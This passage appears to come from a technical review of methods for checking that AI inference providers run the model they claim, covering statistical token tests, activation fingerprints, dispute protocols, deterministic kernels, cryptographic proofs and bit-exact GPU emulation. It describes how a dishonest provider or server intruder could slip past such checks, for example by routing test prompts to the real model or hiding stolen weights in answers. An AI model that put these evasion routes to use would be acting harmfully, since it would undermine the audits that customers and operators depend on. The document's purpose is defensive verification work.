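| 8-bit attention cache | 97 | 97 | 96 |
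| 4-bit weights | 92 | 92 | 93 |
| Wrong seed | 76 | 79 | 85 |

Karvonen and colleagues summarise the results for honest providers as more than 98 per cent agreement. The two smaller models exceeded that figure, but the largest fell short of it when the provider used an A100 GPU or different software. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, so a small numerical difference may change which parts it uses. Karvonen and colleagues say the software's design could equally be responsible for the lower agreement.

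Even with the wrong seed, at least three quarters of the tokens matched, because a language model assigns most of them a probability close to 1. A single matching token is therefore weak evidence, and the verifier needs hundreds or thousands of tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a random batch of tokens from a faulty setup scores worse than a random batch from an honest one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The results below are for Qwen3 30B, the hardest of the three models, with honest results pooled from both types of GPU.

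| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention cache | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. An auditor who has to keep the false accusation rate below 1 per cent would want more tokens, because the AUC restricted to that range was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000.

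The small temperature change was much harder to detect. With false accusations limited to 1 per cent, the test did no better than chance even after 10,000 tokens. It was also poor at detecting a simulated bug that made the server pick at random between the top two tokens 1 per cent of the time. Counting only the largest gaps instead detected this bug reliably with 10,000 tokens.

These failures came from differences between machines that were running the model correctly. When the verifier and provider used the same GPU type, software and division of work, the standard test detected every fault, including the temperature change, within a few thousand tokens. Matching the hardware made little difference for the two smaller models.

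An auditor can already use the method without the provider's help by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the sampling noise and the need for a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's results were close to those of an unmodified BF16 model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template to format prompts, which probably explains much of their difference, so a large difference doesn't show that a service is worse.

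This kind of spot check can catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could run the proper model only when the temperature is zero. Checking ordinary traffic requires the weights, the seeds and the provider's exact sampling procedure. Customers therefore can't use Token-DiFR on a model with secret weights, although the company that owns the model can. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a model by using a smaller one to draft the text.

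### Fingerprints and statistical tests

Other methods need less from the provider or fewer tokens. The table compares the main ones.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The weights, the sampling procedure and the seeds | Small changes, if honest setups vary widely |
| Activation-DiFR | The weights, and fingerprints recorded by the provider | Any fault in sampling |
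| TOPLOC | The weights, and fingerprints recorded by the provider | Any fault in sampling, and compression at its standard threshold |
| Model equality testing | Many answers from the service and from a trusted copy | Subtle changes, and answers adjusted to fit the statistics |
| Rank-based uniformity test | One answer per prompt from the service, about 100 from a trusted copy, and the copy's probabilities | 8-bit compression |
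| Ventor-QTest | Many repeated answers from the service, and a trusted copy's probabilities | Services that recognise the test |

Activation-DiFR compares activations instead of tokens. Activations are the several thousand numbers a model uses internally to represent each token. The provider condenses this list of numbers into a short fingerprint by multiplying it by a random matrix, which approximately preserves the distances between lists. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the fingerprints. This reveals small differences even when both sides pick the same token. On Qwen3 30B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999.

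TOPLOC, an earlier method by Ong and colleagues, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC needed more data than Activation-DiFR for the same accuracy. With the provider's model on an A100 and the verifier's on an H200, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit attention cache at an AUC of 0.999, while Activation-DiFR needed 7.25.

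Fingerprints can show that the right model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model, run the right model over the finished text, and submit perfect fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that running both models would cancel the savings. That seems too strong, because they estimate that a single pass over finished text is several times more efficient than generating it, so cheating would be less profitable but might still save money.

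Auditors can test the distribution of a service's outputs without internal data from the provider. In model equality testing, Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, and measure how often the characters or tokens of two answers agree. If answers from the two sources agree less than answers from the same source do, the service is probably running something different. In the rank-based uniformity test, Zhu and colleagues use the trusted copy's probabilities to rank the service's choices. If both run the same model, every rank should be equally common.

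Wu and colleagues' method, Ventor-QTest, sends the same prompt many times and counts the answers. Suppose that the trusted copy says "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent, and that 100 requests to the service give 60 and 40. A standard measure of the difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.023.

Even a perfect copy would rarely give exactly 70 and 30, so its divergence would average about 0.005 by chance. Wu and colleagues estimate this chance level by simulation and subtract it. They also collect longer answers in separate runs, because a service that spreads its traffic over many machines may be fine on average but occasionally very wrong.

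When the method was applied to seven services running DeepSeek models, the average and extreme deviations had little detectable connection with accuracy on a difficult science test. On longer computer tasks, success declined with more exposure to the service with pronounced extreme deviations. These findings are tentative because they cover only seven services, but the decline would make sense, since one bad stretch can ruin a long task.

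Providers can manipulate tests based on simple statistics, such as cross-entropy, more easily than Token-DiFR. Cross-entropy measures how unlikely the tokens are, on average, according to the trusted copy. Compressing a model usually raises it, and lowering the temperature brings it back down. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit model from 1 to about 0.89, a detector based on cross-entropy did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the change, because the individual tokens no longer matched what the trusted copy would generate with the same seed.

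A provider that recognises test prompts can defeat any of these methods by sending those prompts to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. Keeping the prompts secret helps only until the provider learns them. Wu and colleagues add that an auditor can't tell from text alone which part of a service changed, or whether the change was deliberate.

### The cost of tolerance

Machines that correctly run the same model can give slightly different outputs, so a test that accepts all of them must tolerate differences of that size. A provider can therefore change the model without failing the test if the effect on the outputs stays within this tolerance. The size of the tolerance is partly a matter of judgement.

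The Hugging Face results for Qwen3 30B show how difficult that judgement can be. Leaving aside tokens that the verifier's settings excluded, the average gap was 0.06 for the honest Hugging Face setup and 0.05 for the 4-bit model. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for Qwen3 30B because the deviations were too large to treat as noise. When they included those runs, the test could no longer easily distinguish an 8-bit attention cache from an honest setup. It could still detect 4-bit weights, probably because these produced excluded tokens almost five times as often.

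Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler way to set the allowance, by making a small deliberate change, such as using an 8-bit attention cache, and accepting anything that deviates no more than that. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap is about 0.01 with this change and 0.04 with 4-bit weights. A provider could then use 4-bit weights for roughly a quarter of its traffic and keep its overall average near the limit. An auditor could guard against this by testing long answers individually, since a few hundred tokens are usually enough to detect a 4-bit model.

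The allowance also matters for security, because an intruder who controls a company's servers might try to smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues calculate how much information could get out this way without the answers failing verification.

One verification system logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server checks a random sample of the answers, and an intruder trying to hide information in them can't predict which ones it will pick. At each position, the verifier has a set of tokens that it would accept as the result of honest rounding. If the set contains only one token, the intruder can't convey anything there. If it contains N tokens, the choice can convey at most log₂ N bits, so eight tokens allow three bits. Adding these limits across an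 answer gives an upper bound on how much information the intruder can hide in it without being detected if it is checked, whatever method they use.

In the experiments, rounding left more than one plausible token at only about 2 per cent of positions. If each of those positions had exactly two plausible tokens, a 1,000-token answer could carry at most 20 bits. Without verification, each token could be chosen freely from a vocabulary of about 130,000, and an answer of the same length could carry roughly 17,000 bits.

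The measured bound is looser than this example because the estimates of rounding's effects are imperfect. About 0.1 per cent of honest tokens from Qwen3 30B received the worst possible rating. Treating all of these as attacks would raise too many false alarms, but ignoring them would let the intruder use any token in the vocabulary. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second check. If a token gets a bad rating but is among the model's eight highest-scoring tokens before noise is added, the verifier treats it as only suspicious and counts it as three bits.

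With a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, this check would limit the intruder to less than 0.5 per cent of the information that unverified answers could carry, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 times as long. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then, the company may have found the intruder or replaced the model.

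The calculation assumes that the logs and the verification server are secure, and that the intruder has no other way to get data out. It also depends on the prompts. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) found that the bound is weaker when an attacker chooses the prompts.

The verifier could allow for less rounding error if its machine agreed more closely with the provider's. When both ran Qwen3 30B on an H200 with the same software, about 99.9 per cent of tokens matched. If the verifier replayed the provider's arithmetic exactly, there would be no rounding differences to allow for.

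## Settling disputes with error bounds, logs or cryptographic proofs

An auditor can use statistical thresholds on tokens to flag a suspicious provider, but the provider can reply that its hardware rounds differently. A referee then has to decide who is right, usually without the resources to run the whole model. The referee could accept any difference small enough to be rounding error, or the parties could agree in advance on a computation that gives identical results on all honest machines.

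### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, designed a system that accepts small differences and lets the referee check one operation instead of a whole model. An operation is a single step of the network's program, such as a matrix multiplication, and their test models have between 1,000 and 5,000 of them. The process works as follows:

1. The model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operations, along with an error limit for each operation.
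2. The provider answers a request and publishes a hash that covers the input, the output and the setup. If nobody objects within a set time, the answer stands.
3. An auditor who reruns the model and finds too large a difference opens a dispute.
4. The provider splits the list of operations into consecutive parts and publishes hashes of the values that enter and leave each part.
5. The auditor reruns the parts and picks the first one whose output differs too much. This means accepting all the earlier parts, so both sides now agree on the inputs to the disputed one.
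6. They split that part again, and continue until one operation remains.

The published hashes prevent the provider from changing its claims during the dispute. They form a Merkle tree, in which each hash is computed from the hashes below it, so the single hash at the top depends on all the data. The provider can therefore prove that one weight matrix belongs to the published model by sending a few hashes rather than the whole file.

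In the tests, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds with two-way splits. For the language model BERT-large, splitting into 12 parts reduced this from 11 rounds to about three. With two-way splits, the auditor did between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation during a dispute as one run of the model requires.

The search also keeps the error limits small. Worst-case errors build up from layer to layer, so a limit on the output of a deep network would be too wide to be useful. Once the parties agree on the inputs to a single operation, only the rounding within that operation matters. The auditor can then either compare the provider's result with a calculated error bound or have a committee rerun the operation and vote, using tighter limits based on measured errors.

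### A bound for one dot product

The calculated bound comes from the same standard formula as before. Take a dot product of 4,096 terms in FP32, where each term is close to 1 in size and the signs are random. Each term goes through at most 4,096 roundings, one when the computer multiplies and the rest as it adds. The unit roundoff is 2⁻²⁴ and the sizes of the terms add up to about 4,096, so the error is at most about

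4,096 × 2⁻²⁴ × 4,096 = 1.

With random signs, the true sum is typically about 64 in size, the square root of 4,096, so an error of 1 would be substantial. The actual error is usually far smaller. Each addition introduces an error of roughly 0.4 × 2⁻²⁴ times the running total, and if these errors are random, they largely cancel and combine to about 0.00007. The bound is about 14,000 times larger because it allows for a running total that climbs to 4,096 and for rounding errors that all have the same sign.

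Yao and colleagues therefore prefer a probabilistic bound, which replaces the number of roundings with four times its square root. In this example it gives

4 × 64 × 2⁻²⁴ × 4,096 ≈ 0.06,

which is still more than 800 times the typical error. The bound holds for any one sum with a probability of at least 99.93 per cent, provided the rounding errors are independent and average zero. A matrix product can contain millions of sums, so this probability alone doesn't guarantee that an honest provider will always pass. The assumption also fails on matrix units that always round in one direction, such as those Xie and colleagues found. Yao and colleagues assume standard rounding and ran their tests in FP32.

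Their measurements show a similar gap. For Qwen3-8B, most calculated errors were between 0.001 and 0.01, while most measured errors were between 0.000001 and 0.00001.

### Limits based on measured errors

To set the tighter limits, Yao and colleagues ran each model with 50 inputs on four types of NVIDIA GPU. They compared the output of every operation between each pair of GPUs and recorded the distribution of differences, including the median and the 99th percentile. For each percentile, they took the largest value across all inputs and GPU pairs and tripled it. A provider has to stay within the limit at every percentile, so it can't introduce errors into thousands of numbers that are as large as those ordinary hardware differences cause in only a few.

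They then altered the results of operations throughout the network, keeping every change within the limits, to try to make the model choose a different class or token. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The ranges cover five groups of targets, from those closest to the original choice to those furthest behind.

| Limit | BERT-large | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
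| Worst-case bound | 15 to 59% | 0% | 6 to 13% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 0.6 to 2.4% |
| Measured errors, loosest setting | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The limits based on measured errors also caused no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs. But the attack study did not focus on near-ties, which are the easiest choices to change, so it does not rule out a provider steering the model between two plausible words. Even in the closest group for Qwen3-8B, the target token started about 18 points behind on average, and at the loosest setting the attacker could reduce that gap by about 2 points. This is far too little to force an arbitrary token, but it would probably be enough wherever the model's second choice is less than 2 points behind, which is common in ordinary text.

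Yao and colleagues suggest breaking near-ties with a fixed rule, such as choosing the token that comes first alphabetically. Two honest machines could still get different answers on whether the gap between two tokens' scores is small enough for the rule to apply.

When there is no dispute, the system adds little overhead for the provider. The settings it needs slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3 per cent, excluding the overhead of moving a BF16 service to FP32. Someone also has to rerun a share of the answers, or nobody will open a dispute. If audits catch 5 per cent of cheating and never accuse an honest provider, the penalty must be more than 20 times what the provider saves by cheating in order to deter it. A new type of GPU or a software update may also push differences between honest runs outside the old limits, in which case someone has to measure the errors again.

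### Replaying training with a log of rounding decisions

Error limits are harder to apply to training because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences grow. In *Verde Verification System In Production*, the company Gensyn raises this objection to tolerance-based checks. Yao and colleagues argue that the parties could compare one training step at a time, starting from agreed weights, but they tested only inference.

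*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses rounding to remove most differences between results from different GPUs. The company training the model computes in FP64 and rounds each layer's output to FP32, and an auditor with a different GPU does the same. The two FP64 results differ only in their last few digits, so they usually round to the same FP32 number.

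The exceptions are values that lie almost exactly halfway between two FP32 numbers. Suppose both sides round to two decimal places:

| | Trainer's result | Auditor's result | Trainer rounds to | Auditor rounds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a halfway point | 1.23499 | 1.23501 | 1.23 (down) | 1.24 (up) |
| Near a rounded value | 1.23001 | 1.22999 | 1.23 (down) | 1.23 (up) |

In the first row, the auditor can fix the mismatch by copying the trainer's decision to round down. In the second row, both sides already round to the same value, so copying "down" would create a mismatch by turning the auditor's 1.22999 into 1.22. The trainer therefore records "up" or "down" only for values close enough to a halfway point, and "ignore" for all others.

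With these logs, the researchers exactly reproduced whole training runs on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. When they rounded from FP64 without a log, the runs still diverged.

The main drawback is the storage the log needs. After compression, it takes 96 megabytes per training step for ResNet-50 and 20 for GPT-2. The ResNet-50 run lasted about 78,000 steps, so a complete log would take up roughly 7.5 terabytes. The auditor needed only about 25 of the 456 million entries for each step, but nobody can yet predict which ones. The method also made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

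If the final weights still differ, the two sides compare hashes of the weights they saved during training to find the first step where the hashes differ. A judge then has to rerun only that part.

A dishonest trainer who knows which GPU the auditor uses could choose rounding directions to their own advantage. With 25 free choices, one training step has about 33 million possible results. All of them come from the agreed data and settings. Srivastava and colleagues found that GPU rounding changed the model much less than shuffling the training data did. They argue that a trainer couldn't use this freedom to insert a backdoor of their choice, but leave a full analysis to future work.

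### Operations that give the same bits on every GPU

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a log by fixing the order of the arithmetic. Its software library, RepOps, replaces the usual kernels. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so RepOps lets the GPU compute the entries in any order but always adds the terms within an entry in the same sequence. This keeps results constant across different types of GPU, whereas batch-invariant kernels keep them constant on one type.

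In Verde, a client gives the same job to two or more providers and gets the correct result if at least one is honest. If their results differ, a referee finds the first training step where they diverged, then the first operation in that step that produced different results. The search resembles the one in *TAO*, but the parties only need to compare hashes because honest results match to the last bit. The referee reruns at most one operation, and no one has to judge how large a difference is acceptable.

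To make the search possible, providers save the training state at intervals and rerun the disputed interval with more frequent saves. With 20 saves at each level, they rerun about 5 per cent of the training, and the saves take up a few hundred gigabytes for a model with eight billion parameters. With 100 saves, they rerun about 1 per cent but need a few terabytes.

The fixed order leaves parts of the GPU idle. The table shows how much extra time RepOps took compared with ordinary kernels.

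| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100 | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

These figures compare FP32 with FP32, so the slowdown would probably be larger for a provider that currently uses BF16. RepOps was limited to FP32 because too few chips follow the standard in lower precision, and it worked only for programs that run on a single GPU. The client also pays at least twice, since two providers do the same work.

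Arun and colleagues prefer this to rounding logs, which fail if two GPUs ever differ by more than the extra precision can absorb. They also say RepOps suits common low-precision formats, but haven't yet shown this.

Gensyn, where most of the Verde researchers work, has since released RepOps as part of a software package. According to Gensyn's *Introducing REE*, a user picks a supported model and enters a prompt, and the program returns the answer with a receipt that another person can use to reproduce it. A provider has to adopt this software before anyone can check its work, whereas an auditor who emulates the GPU's arithmetic doesn't need the provider to change its kernels.

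### Why cryptographic proofs use whole numbers

All these methods require someone with the weights to repeat at least part of the computation. A cryptographic proof lets a provider convince people who don't have the weights that it did the computation correctly, without their rerunning any of it. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

To produce a cryptographic proof, the provider expresses the whole computation as equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them. The equations need one correct answer for each input. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that floating-point inference doesn't meet this condition unless the provider first fixes the order of every sum. Most systems therefore prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because the order of addition doesn't change a whole-number sum.

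Whole numbers bring a different problem because proof systems work modulo a prime number, which makes large totals wrap around. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 equals 1, and a dishonest provider could claim that the sum really was 1. Solberg's system, Sable, uses a prime of about 2.13 billion. The sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 537 million, which is too small to wrap. Sable includes similar limits for every equation so that no total can wrap.

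The proof then applies to the whole-number model, a quantized version of the original. In Sable, matrix multiplications take 8-bit inputs, and tables replace functions such as exponentials. For Qwen2.5-32B, the quantized version's top token matched the BF16 model's at only 86.3 per cent of positions. Benchmark scores fell less, with two Qwen3 models scoring 1.4 to 1.7 points lower than in BF16 on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

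A provider can't serve the BF16 model and attach proofs about the whole-number one, because the two will soon give different answers. It has to serve the whole-number model to customers, and an evaluator has to test that version too. Solberg wrote a program that serves the whole-number model. For a single request, it generated text slightly faster than a standard server running the model in an 8-bit floating-point format. With 32 requests at once, it ran at 79 per cent of that server's speed.

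### How long a proof takes

In 2024, proofs for large language models were too slow for everyday use. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds to prepare the cryptographic commitments. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues still estimated that a proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the model.

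That estimate is now out of date. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November, and Solberg published Sable the same month. Solberg reports that FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token.

| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
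| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 |

Each time is for one GPU, but the two systems used different GPUs. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. The ratios aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is a fast commercial-style server reading a prompt.

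A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including any random choices of tokens, while a FlashProve proof by default covers only the one token that follows a text. FlashProve's optional check for longer replies is looser. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal them, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is about 141 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one CPU core.

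Without a GPU and specialised software, even a small model is slow to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving the smallest GPT-2 model on a 16-token text took 104 seconds with 32 CPU threads. Reducing the precision of the weights made much less difference to the time than shortening the text.

Proofs of training are still slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes for one training step on 16 images, compared with 6 seconds for their own method. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) reported 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token check on language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took about two more minutes per billion parameters.

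### Rounding limits inside a proof

Song (2026) tries to avoid the whole-number model in *FlashProve-Next* by putting error limits inside the proof. The provider serves its ordinary floating-point model and commits to the intermediate values. The proof recalculates a random sample of operations from the committed inputs and shows that the recorded results lie within the limits for rounding. As in *TAO*, errors can't build up, because each check starts from the provider's own inputs. But the weights stay hidden, and no one has to rerun the model.

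This also removes a privacy problem. When a provider can't produce a proof because its floating-point answer differs from the whole-number one, the failure reveals something about the hidden values in the model. Song found no false rejections in about 3.8 million checks of honest computations.

The proofs are still slow, at 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and sampling weakens their guarantee. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Song chose this setting because common ways to save money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect nearly every operation. In the strictest mode, lowering the limit from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

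## Reproducing a GPU's rounding bit by bit

Rounding logs, RepOps and cryptographic proofs all require the provider to change how it runs the model. But GPU arithmetic is repeatable under fixed conditions, so an auditor could leave the provider's software unchanged and reproduce its arithmetic bit for bit. The auditor could use the same type of GPU, or an ordinary CPU with a program that imitates the GPU's rounding. Using a CPU requires knowing how NVIDIA's matrix units add, which NVIDIA doesn't publish. In 2026, researchers used a CPU to reproduce large matrix products exactly, and then the computation of a small language model.

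### Working out how a matrix unit adds

Badash and colleagues built Hawkeye, a system that sends chosen numbers to a GPU and infers the steps of the calculation from the output. In their tests, each entry of the output is the sum of 16 products and a running total. To find the order of addition, Hawkeye checks whether the GPU adds some of these 17 terms together before adding the others.

Suppose the auditor suspects that the running total and the first eight products form such a group. The test goes as follows:

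1. Give the nine terms in the group large positive and negative values, around 2²⁰, that sum to zero. Set each of the other eight products to 2⁻²⁰.
2. Run the multiplication and record the result.
3. Replace the nine large values with zeros and run it again.
4. Compare the two results. If they are identical, the large values cancelled before they met any of the small ones.

The test works because a matrix unit cuts off low-order bits, so a tiny number disappears if the unit adds it in the same step as a huge one. The table shows, in multiples of 2⁻²⁰, what an A100 returns for three possible groups, according to the structure Hawkeye recovered.

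| Terms given large values | Result with large values | Result with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Running total and products 1 to 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Products 1 and 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Products 9 to 16 | 0 | 9 |

When only products 1 and 2 are large, the running total and products 3 to 8 vanish, so those terms must be added in the same step as the large values. When products 9 to 16 are large, everything else vanishes, because the chip has already combined the other nine terms into one small number. The A100 therefore adds the running total and the first eight products in one step, then adds the remaining eight products to the result. Badash and colleagues tried every possible group and found no other that passed. They found no such group on the H100, because that chip adds all 17 terms in a single step.

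Similar tests show how precise the unit is and how it rounds. When the A100 added products of 1, −1 and a small number, it returned the small number if that was 2⁻²⁴ and zero if it was 2⁻²⁵. It also returned zero for three quarters of 2⁻²⁴. Rounding to nearest would have given 2⁻²⁴, so the unit must truncate. The final conversion to FP32 truncates too. Neighbouring FP32 numbers are 4 apart near 37,748,736, and when the researchers added 3 to that number, the chip returned 37,748,736 instead of the nearer 37,748,740.

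Hawkeye covers three NVIDIA generations (Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper) and three number formats (FP16, BF16 and an 8-bit format). Its CPU program matched the chips on 100,000 random products of 16-by-16 matrices, and it reproduced products of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices exactly. Computing one of these larger products took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor.

Random tests can't prove that such a program is always right, because there are too many possible inputs to try them all. Khattak and Mikaitis estimate that 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers alone have about 10⁷⁷ possible combinations of values. When a user of their software reported a mismatch with real GPUs, Khattak and Mikaitis traced it to extremely small BF16 products. A matrix unit normally aligns a group of products to the largest one, but if all of them are tiny, it aligns them to a fixed exponent instead. Khattak and Mikaitis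 give this exponent as −132 for the A100 and −133 for the H100. Badash and colleagues report the same two values, which suggests that both models are correct.

### From matrix products to a language model

Cankaya tested unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library, with no deterministic modes switched on, and found that language models give identical bits under fixed conditions. The tests covered Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models in formats ranging from BF16 to 4-bit integers, with prompts typically 10,000 tokens long. Some models with weights compressed to integers did not give identical bits. Their dequantization kernels, which convert the integers back to floating point, used atomic additions.

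Cankaya then wrote an emulator, a CPU program that imitates the GPU, for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters and 36 layers. Hawkeye's tests cover only matrix products, but a whole model involves many other steps that round:

- A kernel works through a long sum in a particular order, and the running total at each point affects which bits the matrix unit cuts off next. The emulator follows the same order.
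- Special circuits approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. Cankaya ran the GPU's exponential instruction on every possible 32-bit input and saved the answers in a 4-gigabyte table.
- The GPU stores many intermediate results in BF16, so the emulator rounds to BF16 at the same points.
- In the attention code, the compiler had merged a multiplication and an addition from two separate functions into one operation that rounds once. The emulator does the same.

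Most of the comparisons covered one layer at a time. A layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For the feed-forward block, the emulator matched every intermediate value that Cankaya captured on the A100, L40, L40S and H100, with texts of up to 8,000 tokens. For the attention block, it matched all 71 million values from a 4,000-token text on an A100. Cankaya also found no differences when running the whole model, from input tokens to final scores, but these results cover only the A100 and texts of 32 and 250 tokens. The evidence is therefore much stronger for single layers than for complete runs.

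The emulator initially copied CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source collection of kernels, but PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, a closed NVIDIA library that can add in a different order. On an L40 with a 256-token text, switching between the two changed 71 per cent of the values in the output of the feed-forward block's last matrix product, typically by only one or two units in the last digit. To imitate cuBLAS, Cankaya queried it for the kernel used for each matrix shape and matched those kernels to four orders of addition. The emulator then reproduced cuBLAS in every reported test except one, with 100-token texts on an H100, where 37.9 per cent of the values from one matrix product still differed.

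### Rounding as a fingerprint

The statistical tests described earlier treat rounding as noise, so they have to tolerate small differences, which a dishonest provider could use to hide changes. Cankaya argues that exact replay makes it possible to use rounding as evidence. The last bits of an output depend on the chip, the kernels and often the batch size. If they match the auditor's replay, the provider probably used the setup it declared. A mismatch means that either the declaration is wrong or there was an error in the original run or the replay.

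Cankaya is mainly concerned with international agreements to restrict AI development. A country might let inspectors check the declared work in a data centre but secretly add extra requests to each batch. If a batch declared as seven requests was actually run with eight, the rounding errors in the seven declared answers would often differ from those in a real batch of seven.

Only an exact comparison is sensitive enough to detect this. In another experiment, Cankaya ran models on one type of GPU and replayed them with a different setup on another type, without emulation. The table compares the size of the resulting differences with that of differences caused by the change of GPU alone, during prompt processing.

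| Change in the setup | Size of the difference (change of GPU alone = 1) |
|---|---|
| Another compression method for 4-bit weights | 26.7 |
| Other attention software | 10.5 |
| Another batch size | 1.08 |
| Another number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 |

An auditor could detect a change of compression method or attention software this way, but could not distinguish the effects of batch size or GPU count from differences between chips.

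The fingerprint identifies a combination of hardware and software rather than an individual machine. In Cankaya's tests, an H200 gave the same outputs as two versions of the H100. The A100 and L40S gave different outputs in FP16 even though their FP16 matrix units are identical, so at least part of that difference must have had another cause, probably the kernels that the library chose for each chip.

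A provider can save a hash of the model's internal values at the last layer and last token of a long text, instead of storing every intermediate value for the auditor. These values depend on nearly everything the model computed before them, so an earlier change in rounding will usually alter the hash. The auditor's replay must be exact for this check to work, because even a one-bit difference in the hashed values would change the hash.

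To replay a computation exactly, the auditor needs the same records as a team that wants to repeat an evaluation word for word, including any custom kernels and the batch size at every step. The provider also has to keep separate records of how its GPUs divided the work when reading prompts and when generating text. Servers often do both in the same step, for different requests, and the provider then has to log which of the two each request involved and how long its text was.

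Software versions may not be enough to identify the kernels if a program chooses them by timing, as TensorFlow did in the tests on image classifiers. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a timing-based search on nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on the same GPU changed the chosen configuration for one shape, because several candidates were almost equally fast. A provider whose software chooses kernels this way should therefore record the chosen configurations too.

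### How many records to check

The auditor can replay a random sample of the provider's records instead of all of them. If a share p of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is true with probability 1 − p. The chance that a sample of k records contains at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose one record in 1,000 is false (p = 0.001) and the auditor replays 3,200. The chance of missing every false record is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 0.04, so the auditor has a 96 per cent chance of catching the provider. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample.

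This calculation assumes that every false record fails the replay. If half of them happen to have the right bits, p is effectively 0.0005 and the chance of detection falls to 80 per cent.

It also assumes that the auditor draws the records independently. Cankaya gets 3,200 records by taking 50 batches of 64. But a provider that adds a hidden request to a batch falsifies every record in that batch. If it does this to one batch in 1,000, checking 50 batches gives only a 5 per cent chance of catching it. The auditor should instead take one record from each of 3,200 batches. With an emulator, this shouldn't take more computation for an ordinary model, because the rounding depends on the number and length of the other requests but not on their words.

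Cankaya estimates the cost for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, with records of 6,000 tokens each. At two operations per parameter, the sample requires

3,200 × 6,000 × 2 × 100 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

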